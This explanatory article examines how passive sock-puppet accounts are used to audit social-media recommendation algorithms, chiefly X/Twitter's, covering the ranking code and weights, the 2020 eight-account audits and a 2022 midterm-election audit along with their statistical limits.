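# Passive sock-puppet accounts as a way to audit social-media recommendation algorithms

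## How recommendation feeds work and how test accounts probe them

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is the software a social-media platform uses to decide what each user sees. It picks posts from a very large stock, predicts which ones the user will react to, and puts them in order. The result is an algorithmic feed, such as "For You" on X (formerly Twitter). Several platforms also offer a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The companies keep most of the settings and nearly all of the logs private, so outsiders usually have to infer from the feeds whether a recommender favours one party or promotes false stories.

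In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open artificial accounts, run them by script and record what the platform shows them. In a passive audit, the accounts follow other accounts and load their own feeds, but never post, like, repost or reply. If two passive accounts are shown different posts, the cause must be something other than their likes and replies. There are several possible causes, and which ones matter depends on how the platform builds a feed.

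### How a feed comes together

No platform can score every post for every user each time the app opens, so recommendation systems usually work in two stages. In the design that *Agentic AI* (2026) describes for services such as YouTube and Instagram, the system retrieves a manageable set of candidates, then ranks them with a scoring model, and further layers enforce safety and content rules. Ranking criteria have changed over the years. YouTube started with clicks and moved to watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012. Instagram replaced chronological order with ranking by engagement in 2016, and TikTok built its feed from how people watch, without needing to know which accounts they follow.

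X is the best worked example because it has published so much of its code, starting in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt that first version for a simulation. In that version, the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts each time a user opened For You. Roughly half were in-network posts, from accounts the user followed. The rest were out-of-network posts, which the system found partly by sorting people into communities of similar interests. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, count some 145,000 of these communities, covering about 20 million accounts. X's README for the same repository, *the algorithm*, also lists a graph of users' interactions with posts, which the system searches for more candidates.

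A simple model called the Light Ranker then cut the pool down. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker read several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and produced a set of probabilities for every remaining post: that this user would like it, reply to it, repost it, click through to the author's profile, and so on. The score was a weighted sum,

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

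in which each p is the predicted probability of one kind of action and each w is the weight the company gives to that action. A reply carried 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. Filters took out posts that were too old, that the user had already seen or that carried a safety flag, some of them before the ranking and some after it.

S is a prediction of how people will react to a post. Accuracy and quality affect it only to the extent that they change what people click. Li and Gao add that, because the terms are summed, many expected quick likes can make up for a lack of expected replies.

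### What X has published since 2023

*What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that the first release omitted key parameters, feature sets, model weights and the data. The engagement weights came from a separate README file, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms often adjust such weights. Twitter had already changed the file once since releasing the code.

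A second large release followed in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through its roughly 615,000 lines, from the finished timeline to everything it depends on, and found 13 places where the running code relies on something X did not publish. These include the ranking model and the 30 ranking weights, which are all set to 0.0 in the public code and take their real values from a configuration that X keeps private. The update also introduced Grok, X's language model, to label posts as spam, gore or low quality, and by political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the political label is only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score or model input in the release that uses it.

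In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository, whose README describes the version of 15 May 2026 (X, 2026). Candidates now come from two sources, Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder stores recent posts and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches all other posts. It converts the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. A transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) then takes the user's history and each candidate as input and predicts 15 actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that the transformer learns relevance from what the user has liked, replied to and shared.

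In this design, the follow list mainly determines which in-network posts are eligible to appear. Engagement history guides the search for out-of-network posts and largely determines the order of posts. Because passive accounts have no engagement history, passive audits leave out the input the current model relies on most.

The production weights for the new system were released on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) lists the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The large negative weights drew a strong reaction, and the next day X's developers clarified that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that the particular viewer will take the action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less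 likely than a like.

Suppose the model gives a post a 10 percent chance of a like, 1 percent each for a reply and a repost, and 0.1 percent for "not interested". The post's score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.043, or about 0.067. If the viewer's follow network doesn't include the author, the system multiplies the score by 0.75, which lowers it to 0.050. The system also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts a few thousand candidates at the start, 50 after scoring and 35 shown to the viewer. The extra 15 allow for posts that fail the visibility checks, which come last.

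The newest release of X's public code dates from early December 2026. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release with the help of the AI model Claude, counts 211 files and about 15,000 new lines. "Not interested" now has a weight of −55.72, and a like has a weight of 0.708. The penalty has grown since August in absolute terms, but it has fallen relative to a like, from about 86 likes to just under 79. X can now also withhold the points for predicted replies from a post that Grok labels as fishing for replies. Mick could not confirm that this feature is live, because one switch is not in the public code.

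X's published recommendation system changes over time, and the live one changes faster. Elon Musk said in March 2023 that updates would come every 24 to 48 hours, but the original repository has had two substantive updates since. Li and Gao treat posts from the 2024 US election as products of the 2023-era algorithm, so an audit from that autumn tested a different system from the one X describes today.

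### What an account reveals without engaging

X can infer a fair amount about an account that has followed a few dozen others but never interacted with a post. The follow list indicates the account's interests and, if it includes politicians or partisan media, probably its politics. X also collects information at sign-up. When Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) created 120 accounts to audit X for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, the platform required each one to select at least three interests. The researchers used a program to choose these at random, gave the accounts random birthdates between 1990 and 1999, and collected the feeds through a VPN, which masks where a connection comes from.

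Those precautions look sensible given the code. According to X's May 2026 README, the system loads the user's IP address, from which a platform can estimate location, before it builds a feed. It also loads followed topics, starter packs, mutual follows and a record of what it has already served. Language matters too, since according to Mick, X now promotes new posts by smaller accounts only to people who read the post's language. An app can also detect what device it is running on, though X's README lists no role for the device in ranking. Randomising such details spreads their influence evenly across the groups, without removing it, so that it is not mistaken for an effect of the follow network.

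Viewing time is harder to neutralise. Platforms record implicit signals, meaning behaviour that involves no deliberate action on a post, such as how long it stays on the screen. "Dwell" is among the 15 actions that X's transformer predicts, and five of the 30 weights in the 2025 code concern it. A script that scrolls through a feed inevitably generates dwell times. These carry little information about taste if the script scrolls at a steady pace, but stalling on posts with video may make the account look interested in video. Following an author is also one of the predicted actions, with a weight of 4 in August, so a burst of follows on the first day to set up the account could conceivably enter its engagement history.

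Engineers call it a cold start when a recommender must make predictions for an account with little or no history. X's README describes no separate procedure for this case. Thunder has nothing to return for an account that follows nobody, so the whole feed must come from outside the account's network. In autumn 2024, under the older code, Ye and colleagues found that their 30 accounts that followed nobody saw only out-of-network posts, compared with between 55 and 63 percent for the accounts with follows. The "cold start" settings in X's August 2026 configuration concern new authors. Antipov explains that they boost posts with few views from accounts with few followers.

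A recommender's baseline recommendations, which some authors call its "priors", are what it shows an account with no explicit engagement (no likes, reposts, replies or other deliberate actions on posts). These recommendations are not neutral. The model has learned from millions of other people's reactions, and it presumably relies on them when it has little information about an account, then adjusts for signals such as the account's follows and location.

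### Sock puppets and the alternatives

The term "sock-puppet audit" comes from Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who in 2014 distinguished several research designs for auditing platform algorithms. Bekavac and Mayer cite Jack Bandy's later version, which lists five designs: code audits, direct scrapes of public pages, sock-puppet audits, carrier-puppet audits and crowd-sourced audits. A carrier puppet is an artificial account whose actions affect real users, so the distinction matters once audit accounts start liking content.

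The yearly audits that EU law requires of very large platforms have little to do with any of this. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the professional firms behind them use techniques inherited from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. One result cited in the paper shows the weakness of relying on what a company says about its own system. TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed to a set of test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

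Reading published code shows exactly which rules a company has chosen to release, but not what any user sees. Few audits use this method: a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found only one that inspected source code, and it studied news apps. In their own audit, Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of users who had paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 code those multipliers no longer run, and the checkmark is one of many inputs to the ranking model. The code can't show whether the checkmark still helps, and Bekavac and Mayer propose sock-puppet audits as one way to find out. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, raises a similar doubt about how much a partial release can clarify while Grok's part in choosing posts remains unclear.

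An experiment run by the platform combines control with realism, because the company can randomly assign real users to different feeds. Twitter did this to compare its algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and Meta has run similar experiments. But these studies happen only when the company wants them, and only on questions it agrees to study.

Data donated by users, often through a browser extension, shows real feeds shaped by real habits, but researchers have little control over who takes part or what those people did beforehand. If conservative volunteers see more low-quality news than liberal ones, the recommender may be treating them differently, or they may have clicked on more of it for years. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, describe three obstacles in audits with human users. One is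 that people arrive with preferences and past exposures that an auditor can neither fully see nor hold constant. Another is that recruiting them is expensive. The third, which the paper describes as more fundamental, is that auditors have limited control over which types of user take part, and they cannot test how the recommender treats a type that is missing from the pool.

With sock puppets, researchers control the follow network, the birthdate and every action, and can run thirty copies of the same invented person at once, but no real person uses the accounts. Every audit of this type therefore raises the question of ecological validity, that is, whether the results hold for real users. Ye and colleagues deliberately accepted some artificiality. Their accounts followed only media outlets, politicians and party bodies. Real people also follow footballers, friends and cooking accounts, but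 including these would have blurred the political comparison.

### Passive accounts, active accounts and the feedback loop

Morosini and colleagues treat the recommender as an unknown rule with two inputs: an account's visible signals, such as age or location, and its history, which lists everything the platform has served the account so far and what the account did about each item. The rule returns probabilities for the next post. The account's reaction to that post joins the history, which shapes the post after that, creating a feedback loop. Because the number of possible histories grows with every post, an audit can test only a small fraction of them.

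A passive account does not respond to any post. The platform still logs what it has shown the account, and perhaps for how long, but has no deliberate actions to record. Ye and colleagues chose this design because interactions can set off feedback loops that distort the recommender's output, and because left-leaning and right-leaning accounts might react at different rates, which would make them hard to compare.

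Active accounts engage with content, and the researchers decide how. Some follow a fixed script, some act at random, and others let an AI model choose. Morosini and colleagues ran accounts of the last kind on X. An AI model playing a set character decided whether to like a post, follow its author, open the replies or move on. The researchers did not let the accounts write their own posts, in order to limit the effect on other people.

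Researchers differ on which accounts count as passive. Morosini and colleagues class an audit of YouTube by Haroon and colleagues as passive, although its accounts acquired their political leaning by watching videos. An account on X can follow a politician and then do nothing more, but on a platform that learns mainly from viewing, a watch history already gives the recommender a great deal of information, so "passive" is a loose description of an account that has one.

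### Two things called amplification

Writers on recommenders use "amplification" for two processes, and audits encounter both. Algorithmic amplification is how much more often some content appears in the algorithmic feed than in a stated comparison feed. If 30 of every 100 posts in an account's For You feed are political, against 20 of every 100 in its chronological feed, the recommender amplifies political content by 50 percent for that account.

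A measure of amplification means little without the comparison feed. Morosini and colleagues compare For You with Following, the chronological feed on X. That works for a feed as a whole, but not for out-of-network posts, which by definition don't appear in a chronological feed of followed accounts. To study those posts, Ye and colleagues compared the feeds of partisan accounts with the feeds of accounts that followed both sides. The two methods can give different results for the same posts. If For You promotes one celebrity heavily and equally to everyone, the comparison with Following will show strong amplification, but the comparison with balanced accounts will show none.

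Amplification can also mean the reach that a post gains because accounts engage with it. Solarova and colleagues describe both kinds of amplification in the 2024 Romanian election, where networks of inauthentic accounts helped make a marginal candidate more visible on TikTok and the recommender showed the material to more people. "Spread" is the safer word for what the accounts cause. An audit account can cause spread too. When it likes a post on X, the like links the account to the post, and the system that X first published in 2023 searches such links for posts to show to other people.

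## Two audits of Twitter with eight accounts each in spring 2020

Passive audits of Twitter's algorithmic feed date back to spring 2020, when two teams each set up eight accounts that followed other users and scrolled. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, had every account view both the algorithmic and the chronological feed, while Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, assigned each account to one of the two. Later audits, including the one by Ye and colleagues, cite both papers. X has since rewritten the recommender, so the percentages from these two audits do not describe the current feed.

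### Copying a real person's follows

Bandy and Diakopoulos wanted accounts that resembled real people, but Twitter's rules limited how many they could run. They therefore looked for a few users who could each stand for a large group. In February 2020 they collected the roughly 20 million accounts that followed a member of the US Congress and drew 10,000 of them at random, of which 9,020 were public. They gave each user a political score:

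lean = (Republicans followed − Democrats followed) / legislators followed

The score runs from −1 to 1. Users at or below zero went into a left-leaning network and users at or above zero into a right-leaning one, so users who followed both parties equally were in both networks.

Within each network, the researchers linked users who followed some of the same accounts. They measured the strength of each link by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of accounts that both users follow divided by the number that at least one of them follows. Two people who each follow 100 accounts and have 50 in common score 50/150, or one third. The division stops someone who follows thousands of accounts from looking similar to everybody. The researchers then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, and found four large communities on each side. In each community, they chose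 the user with the strongest links to the other members as the "archetype", after checking that the account was probably not a bot.

Each of the eight audit accounts, or puppets, then tried to follow every account its archetype followed. The archetypes followed between about 60 and 690 accounts, and the puppets managed to follow 96 percent of them on average. Some private accounts declined the request, and several public ones blocked the puppet, whose profile identified it as a research bot.

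Copied lists include nonpolitical accounts that a political scientist inventing a list would leave out. One left-leaning archetype followed SportsCenter, TMZ and Ariana Grande as well as CNN and Bernie Sanders, and one on the right followed Hockey Canada and several fitness trainers as well as Donald Trump. But the lists also differ in length and in nonpolitical interests, so if a right-leaning puppet with 60 follows sees something that a left-leaning puppet with 580 does not, politics may not be the cause.

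A puppet that copies an archetype's follow list still lacks the archetype's followers. The archetypes had up to about 820 followers, whereas few people have a reason to follow a research bot. This probably matters more today than it did in 2020. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X changed its code in July 2026 to prioritize posts from people who follow the user back, and hardly anyone follows a puppet back.

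From 10 April to 11 May 2020, a script logged in to each account at 9 am and 9 pm and saved the first 50 posts of both feeds. The puppets never clicked on, liked, answered or reposted anything. Bandy and Diakopoulos say they measured the algorithm "out of the box", with no personalisation beyond the accounts followed, and list this as a limitation. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of visibility on Twitter, describes this as the benefit of automated audits, because user activity does not obscure the baseline recommendations.

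### Fewer links and more strangers

Out-of-network posts made up 55 percent of the average algorithmic feed, about the same as Ye and colleagues found on X four years later. The table gives Bandy and Diakopoulos's other main results, averaged over the eight puppets.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a link to another site | 51% | 18% |
| Share of posts from the ten most frequent accounts | 52% | 24% |
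| Different accounts seen in the month | 663 | 1,169 |
| Posts from "bipartisan" accounts | 31% | 18% |
| Posts on the politics of COVID-19 | 15% | 17% |
| Posts on COVID-19 and health | 12% | 8% |
| Posts on COVID-19 deaths | 5% | 2% |

The fall in links is the firmest of these results. All eight puppets showed it, although posts with links made up anywhere from 31 to 81 percent of their chronological feeds. Out-of-network posts, only 12 percent of which had links, explain part of the fall but not all of it. For the overall figure to be 18 percent, roughly a quarter of the in-network posts in the algorithmic feed must have had links, half the rate in the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because it combines averages across accounts, but it suggests that the recommender also favored posts without links when selecting from accounts the puppets followed.

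Bandy and Diakopoulos offer two explanations. People who follow a link may not come back to like the post, which would lower its predicted engagement. Or the model may have learned to keep people on the site. A passive audit cannot distinguish between these, because both produce the same feed. About half of the remaining links in either feed went to news sites. *Curating Quality?*, a follow-up article on the archetype puppets, found a slightly higher proportion of "junk news" among the links in the algorithmic feed, but concluded that the algorithm played a "fairly minor, supporting role" in what users saw. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an audit of Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow, wrongly cites Bandy and Diakopoulos as finding an increase in links.

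The ten most frequent accounts lost more than half their share of the feed. (The paper's introduction gives the fall as 45 to 21 percent, and its results section as 52 to 24.) Dilution alone would have produced almost the same drop, so the drop is not by itself evidence that the recommender holds back dominant voices. Accounts that the puppets did not follow filled 55 percent of the feed. If the followed accounts had kept their old proportions within the remaining 45 percent, the share of the top ten would have fallen from 52 to about 23 percent.

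The partisan result needs more caution. Bandy and Diakopoulos called an account bipartisan if it was popular in communities on both sides, or if at least one left-leaning and one right-leaning puppet saw it. Such accounts became rarer in the algorithmic feeds of seven of the eight puppets. "Niche" accounts took their place, rising from 48 to 69 percent of the feed on the left and from 52 to 59 percent on the right. An account counted as "niche left" if it was not among the popular accounts and only left-leaning puppets saw it. The theatre news account BroadwayWorld is one of the paper's examples. With only eight puppets, most little-known accounts that the puppets don't follow will reach just one of them and be labelled partisan by definition, so a feed with more of these accounts will appear more partisan.

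Bandy and Diakopoulos also measured partisanship using a score that does not depend on the puppets. It is based on the party registration of the Twitter users who shared each news site. By that measure, the algorithmic feed was generally no more one-sided than the chronological one. They write that the echo-chamber effects they saw seem to come mainly from the accounts followed.

Software sorted the posts into 134 clusters by their wording. Four clusters concerned COVID-19, and together they made up 39 percent of the chronological feed and 32 percent of the algorithmic one. Of the four, only the political cluster had a larger share in the algorithmic feed, and only for right-leaning accounts, where it rose from 16 to 20 percent. For left-leaning accounts it stayed at 13 percent. The median post about politics had 247 reposts, compared with 73 for health and 54 for deaths. This pattern is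 consistent with ranking by expected engagement, although Bandy and Diakopoulos treat that explanation as a preliminary hypothesis.

### Four matched pairs

Bartley and colleagues also used eight accounts, but in four pairs. One account in each pair used the algorithmic feed and the other used the chronological feed. According to *Auditing the audits*, a simulation study that reviews both projects, the accounts logged in six times a day and loaded at least 15 posts each time. Each followed between 55 and 59 accounts, which the researchers drew at random from a list of popular pro-science and anti-science accounts that posted about COVID-19. No real person has such a follow list, but the researchers knew exactly what was in each one, and all eight were about the same length.

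The accounts took no deliberate action on any post. According to Bartley's later web summary of the project, also called *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, they scrolled through about 30 posts per visit for around three weeks and occasionally paused on one for a few seconds. If Twitter recorded viewing time in 2020, those pauses were an implicit signal, and the accounts were slightly less passive than they appear.

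Bartley and colleagues report that the algorithmic feed showed older and more popular posts than the chronological feed, and made exposure to the followed accounts more unequal. Because a chronological feed starts with the newest posts available, almost any other order will show older ones, so only the size of the age gap is informative. Age also complicates the popularity finding, since an older post has had more time to collect likes before it appears in the puppet's feed. The web summary largely removes this problem by comparing the likes that posts ultimately gathered, and the posts in the algorithmic feed were still more popular.

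Bartley and colleagues' finding on inequality seems to contradict that of Bandy and Diakopoulos. Both teams studied how evenly a feed distributes its posts among accounts. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same number of posts and approaches 1 if a single account has nearly all of them. Bandy and Diakopoulos found that it fell from 0.72 in the chronological feed to 0.59 in the algorithmic feed. But they counted every account that appeared, while Bartley and colleagues counted only accounts the puppet followed.

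A small example shows how both can be right. A user follows ten accounts. In 50 posts of the chronological feed, one busy account has 23 posts and the other nine have 3 each. In 50 posts of the algorithmic feed, the busy account has 11, the other nine have 1 each, and thirty accounts the user doesn't follow have 1 each. Among posts from followed accounts, the busy account's share rises from 46 to 55 percent and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.45. Across the whole feed, its share falls to 22 percent and the coefficient falls to about 0.2. The user sees posts from more people overall, but the posts from followed accounts are less evenly spread. Whether the algorithmic feed counts as more diverse depends on whether the follow list or the whole feed is what matters, and reporting only one of the two figures means choosing between them.

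### One account with two feeds, or two accounts with one each

Both designs compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, but they are vulnerable to different errors. When one account reads both feeds, as in Bandy and Diakopoulos's audit, the follow list, sign-up details and account age are the same for both, but reading one feed may change what appears in the other. The code that X published in 2023 removes posts the user has already seen. If Twitter also did this in 2020, a script that opened the chronological feed first would have caused those posts to be removed from the algorithmic feed it opened a minute later. The two feeds would then differ more than they would for someone who reads only one. An auditor can reduce this effect by alternating which feed the script opens first, or check for it by comparing visits that began with different feeds.

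A chronological feed of 50 posts also covers only a short time for an account that follows hundreds of others, so one collected at 9 am over-represents accounts that post in the morning. Bandy and Diakopoulos dealt with this by collecting everything the followed accounts had posted, and found that this larger set was practically indistinguishable from the chronological feed on their measures.

With matched accounts, neither feed can affect the other, and each account has the history of a user who keeps to one setting. But the auditor has to assume that both accounts in a pair would have seen the same things under the same setting. Platforms constantly test changes on random groups of users, and a test may include only one account of a pair. An author may block one account but not the other, or one account may trigger a security check and miss a day. With four pairs, one such event can noticeably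 change the average. To account for this, the auditor can put both accounts of an extra pair on the same feed and measure how much the content they see differs. Any difference between the feeds should be clearly larger than that.

Some comparisons require separate accounts. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* used ten matched pairs to compare accounts that grew their follow networks through Twitter's suggestions with accounts that ignored them. One account can't do both, because each new follow changes what the platform suggests next. When any user can switch between two feeds, reading both from one account seems better, because differences between accounts are harder to detect and correct than the effects of reading order. This design also suits the later analysis of paired feeds with mixed-effects models, which give each account its own baseline.

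### What eight accounts can support

In *How we Audited Twitter’s Timeline Curation Algorithm*, on Towards Data Science, Bandy accepts that eight accounts cannot capture patterns across the whole platform, but points out that the main effects appeared in all eight. He compares the work to "digital shoe-leather reporting".

Simple probability supports him on the first point. If the choice of feed had no effect on links, each puppet would be equally likely to show a rise or a fall, and all eight would agree by luck once in 128 tries. At least seven would agree about 7 percent of the time, so the bipartisan accounts' result of seven out of eight is much weaker evidence. With only four pairs, all four would agree by luck once in eight tries, so direction alone provides even weaker evidence. Collecting thousands of posts doesn't solve this, because all the posts in one account's feed depend on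 the same follow list.

Comparisons between left and right are even less reliable, because each side has only four accounts. For example, the growth of political COVID-19 posts on the right is a difference between two averages, and individual puppets' algorithmic feeds ranged from 5 to 34 percent. Even if all four right-leaning puppets had scored higher than all four left-leaning ones, chance alone would produce a complete split, in one direction or the other, one time in 35.

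These odds can't be generalized to Twitter's other users, because the archetypes came from people who followed members of Congress and each was the most typical member of its community, which excluded unusual users. The size of an effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. For example, the share of posts with links in the algorithmic feed ranged from 7 percent for one puppet to 43 percent for another. *Auditing the audits* later used simulated users to test how far such results depend on the number of follows and the length of a session. Bartley writes that the first audit did not reveal anything substantial apart from the differences in age and popularity. His team then ran about 30 accounts for ten months, this time with some of them liking posts.

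## The audit of Twitter during the 2022 US midterm election

Two and a half years after the eight-account audits, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues at the University of Washington ran the same kind of comparison with 18 passive accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2026) reports what those accounts saw in both Twitter feeds from 2 to 25 November 2022, a period that included the midterm vote on 8 November. Elon Musk had completed his purchase of the company on 27 October, but the team saw no sign of major changes to the recommender during data collection, so their figures probably describe the system he inherited.

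### Growing twenty follow networks

Whereas Bandy and Diakopoulos copied their follow lists from real people, Duskin and colleagues grew each of theirs from a single account. They chose five Senate races from the ten that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight expected to be closest, and opened two accounts for each of the ten Republican and Democratic candidates. Each account began by following only its candidate. The researchers gave it a nondescript name, no photo and no biography, and skipped the list of interests that Twitter offered at sign-up.

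*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* describes how the two accounts in each pair grew differently from 21 September. One did not use Twitter's suggestions. Twice a day, its script listed everyone retweeted in the latest 200 posts from the accounts it followed, then followed six of those people at random, with better odds for those retweeted more often. The other account followed whoever appeared in the "Who to Follow" box, typically two or three people at a time, then refreshed the page and repeated this. Each account stopped growing when it followed as many people as the median real follower of its candidate. That took between three and eight weeks, so some networks were still growing when the feed collection began.

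The researchers labeled a followed account as left- or right-leaning if at least 80 percent of its political retweets were of influential accounts on that side. All others counted as neutral, including those that never retweeted politics. Among the sock puppets that started with a Republican, those grown from retweets ended up with 79 percent right-leaning follows on average, compared with 20 percent for those grown from Twitter's suggestions. Two of the latter group eventually followed more people on the left than on the right. The gap was smaller among the sock puppets that started with a Democrat, with 51 percent left-leaning follows for those grown from retweets and 41 percent for those grown from suggestions. The researchers also sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates. Their follow lists fell in between, at 43 percent right-leaning for the Republicans' followers and 47 percent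 left-leaning for the Democrats'.

Twitter's suggestions led into tightly knit groups. Among the suggested accounts, 18 to 19 percent of all possible follow links existed, compared with 7 to 13 percent in the networks grown from retweets, and people returned each other's follows more often. Researchers often treat this structure as the sign of an echo chamber, but these groups were more politically mixed. They also carried less false election material, at least on the right. In the week of the vote, 0.21 percent of posts from the accounts that Republican-seeded accounts followed on Twitter's suggestion concerned an election rumour, compared with 0.74 percent in the networks grown from retweets and 0.62 percent among real followers. For Democratic seeds, the share was below 0.08 percent with both methods. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* bases each of these averages on only four or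 five accounts, and a network that starts from one follow depends heavily on the first few random draws.

For the feed audit, Duskin and colleagues grouped the accounts by the average lean of everyone they followed, rather than by their seeds. The scale ran from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), with cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5. Five accounts were left-leaning (average −0.65), eight neutral (−0.04) and five right-leaning (0.72). All the Republican-seeded accounts grown from retweets ended up with mostly right-leaning follows, and those grown from suggestions generally did not, so the five right-leaning accounts are very likely the five grown from retweets. If so, differences between the right-leaning and neutral accounts may partly reflect how their networks were built.

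The researchers used only 20 accounts because each needed its own authentication. No account followed more than 12 people a day, to stay within Twitter's rules against bulk following. Twitter's moderation still froze some accounts, temporarily or permanently, so that they could not follow anyone new, and suspended one outright. The freezes made the accounts' networks grow unevenly. The restrictions also left gaps in the feed data of two accounts, which the team dropped, reducing the sample to 18. In a matched-pair design like that of Bartley and colleagues, a suspension also spoils the data of the surviving partner. Here each account supplies both of the feeds under comparison, so a suspension removes only one account's data. But the platform under audit decides which accounts remain, and there is no reason to expect it to choose at random.

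The remaining 18 accounts each logged in twice a day, at random times between roughly 6 and 9 a.m. and between 6 and 9 p.m. Pacific time. In each session, they saved about the first 50 posts of each feed, excluding advertisements. Over 24 days, this produced 48 sessions per account, 1,728 feed readings (18 accounts × 48 sessions × 2 feeds) and 90,544 posts.

### The isolation argument, step by step

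Morosini and colleagues treat a recommender as a rule that takes an account's signals and its history. For the argument here it helps to split the follow network off from the other signals. An account's algorithmic feed at time t is then

A = R(N, P, H, t)

where R is the recommender, N the follow network, P the profile signals (location, language, device, age of the account) and H the engagement history. The t stands for the stock of posts available at that moment. The chronological feed is much simpler:

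C = L(N, t)

L only lists the newest posts from the accounts in N.

If the accounts liked and replied to posts, their engagement history H would create a feedback loop with the recommender. By the 48th session, a difference between two accounts might come from their follow networks N, or from one early like whose effect had compounded since. Passive accounts avoid this problem because H stays empty (∅) throughout, so engagement is the same for all accounts while N varies.

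The next step is to read both feeds of one account in the same session, so that N, P and t are the same on both sides. Take some measurable property m of a feed, such as the share of posts about the election. The difference

D(N) = m[R(N, P, ∅, t)] − m[L(N, t)]

should then come from the recommender, apart from chance. Last, the researcher compares D for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning networks, to find out whether the recommender's effect depends on whom an account follows. Duskin and colleagues did this with mixed-effects regressions, which estimate one term for the feed, one for the network's leaning and one for the combination of the two.

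D covers only the recommender's baseline recommendations for an account with a network but no engagement history, so it is narrower than "the effect of the algorithm". For a user with years of likes, the difference could be larger, smaller or reversed, and the audit provides no evidence about which.

The audit accounts followed other users but deliberately gave Twitter no other signals about their interests. A table that Twitter published with its 2023 code lists 18 kinds of user signal for finding candidate posts, from follows and likes to blocks and uploaded address books. Follows alone still gave Twitter a good deal to work from, because nearly every component in the table uses them, including those that sort users into communities and search for out-of-network posts. The exception is the light ranker, which learns from likes, retweets, replies and clicks. In a description of the system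 from the same period, Twitter calls a model named Real Graph the most important part of ranking in-network posts. Real Graph predicts how likely one user is to engage with another, and for a passive account it has to do this without any past interactions.

Part of the out-of-network search also starts from what the accounts a user follows have recently engaged with, so it draws on the likes and retweets of hundreds of other people. The audit removes the feedback loop between the recommender and the audit account, but the people that account follows still have their own feedback loops with the recommender, and these affect what appears in the audit account's feed.

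The paper's second reason for keeping the accounts passive is statistical, since engagement would make them differ in ways unrelated to their networks. Election posts made up 27.7 percent of what left-leaning accounts saw, 31.4 percent for right-leaning accounts and 14.6 percent for neutral ones. If every account had liked one in ten of the election posts it saw, the partisan accounts would have given about twice as many likes as the neutral ones. The groups would then have differed in activity as well as in politics.

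Liking at random avoids that particular problem and creates another. Let s² be the variance between accounts that comes from their networks, and h² the variance that random likes add. The average over n accounts has a standard error of

√((s² + h²) / n)

If h² is as large as s², the team needs 36 accounts instead of 18 for the same precision, and the platform had made it hard to keep 20 running. Passive accounts gain precision by leaving out a real source of variation, since users differ in what they like. Duskin and colleagues also give an ethical reason for keeping the accounts passive, which is that active ones could boost misleading posts during an election. They note that most users rarely post anyway.

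### Where the isolation is incomplete

The argument requires N to come from somewhere other than R, but for half of the original 20 accounts, N came from Twitter's own suggestions. *Account Recommendations*, an X help page on the service behind "Who to Follow", lists the signals the service uses today, including location inferred from the IP address, device type, days since sign-up and the posts the user has been shown. The page also lists the home timeline among the products the service powers. In the README for the older code, X describes the service as a source of both accounts to follow and posts from those accounts.

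The growth method affects D. Suppose Twitter suggests that an account follow a certain talk-show host. If the account ignores the suggestion, the host's posts may appear in the algorithmic feed as out-of-network posts but can't appear in the chronological one, so they add to the difference. If the account follows the host, the same posts become in-network and appear in both feeds, and the difference shrinks. The chronological feed of an account that accepts all of Twitter's suggestions is therefore already partly recommended, so comparing the two feeds will tend to understate how much the platform shaped what the account saw. The regressions adjust for growth method, but only as a difference in baseline. Estimating D separately for the two halves would be a direct check, but it would have to exclude the right-leaning group if that group really contains only one growth method.

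The accounts grown from retweets have less of this problem, but they don't avoid it entirely. People retweet what they come across, much of it in their own algorithmic feeds.

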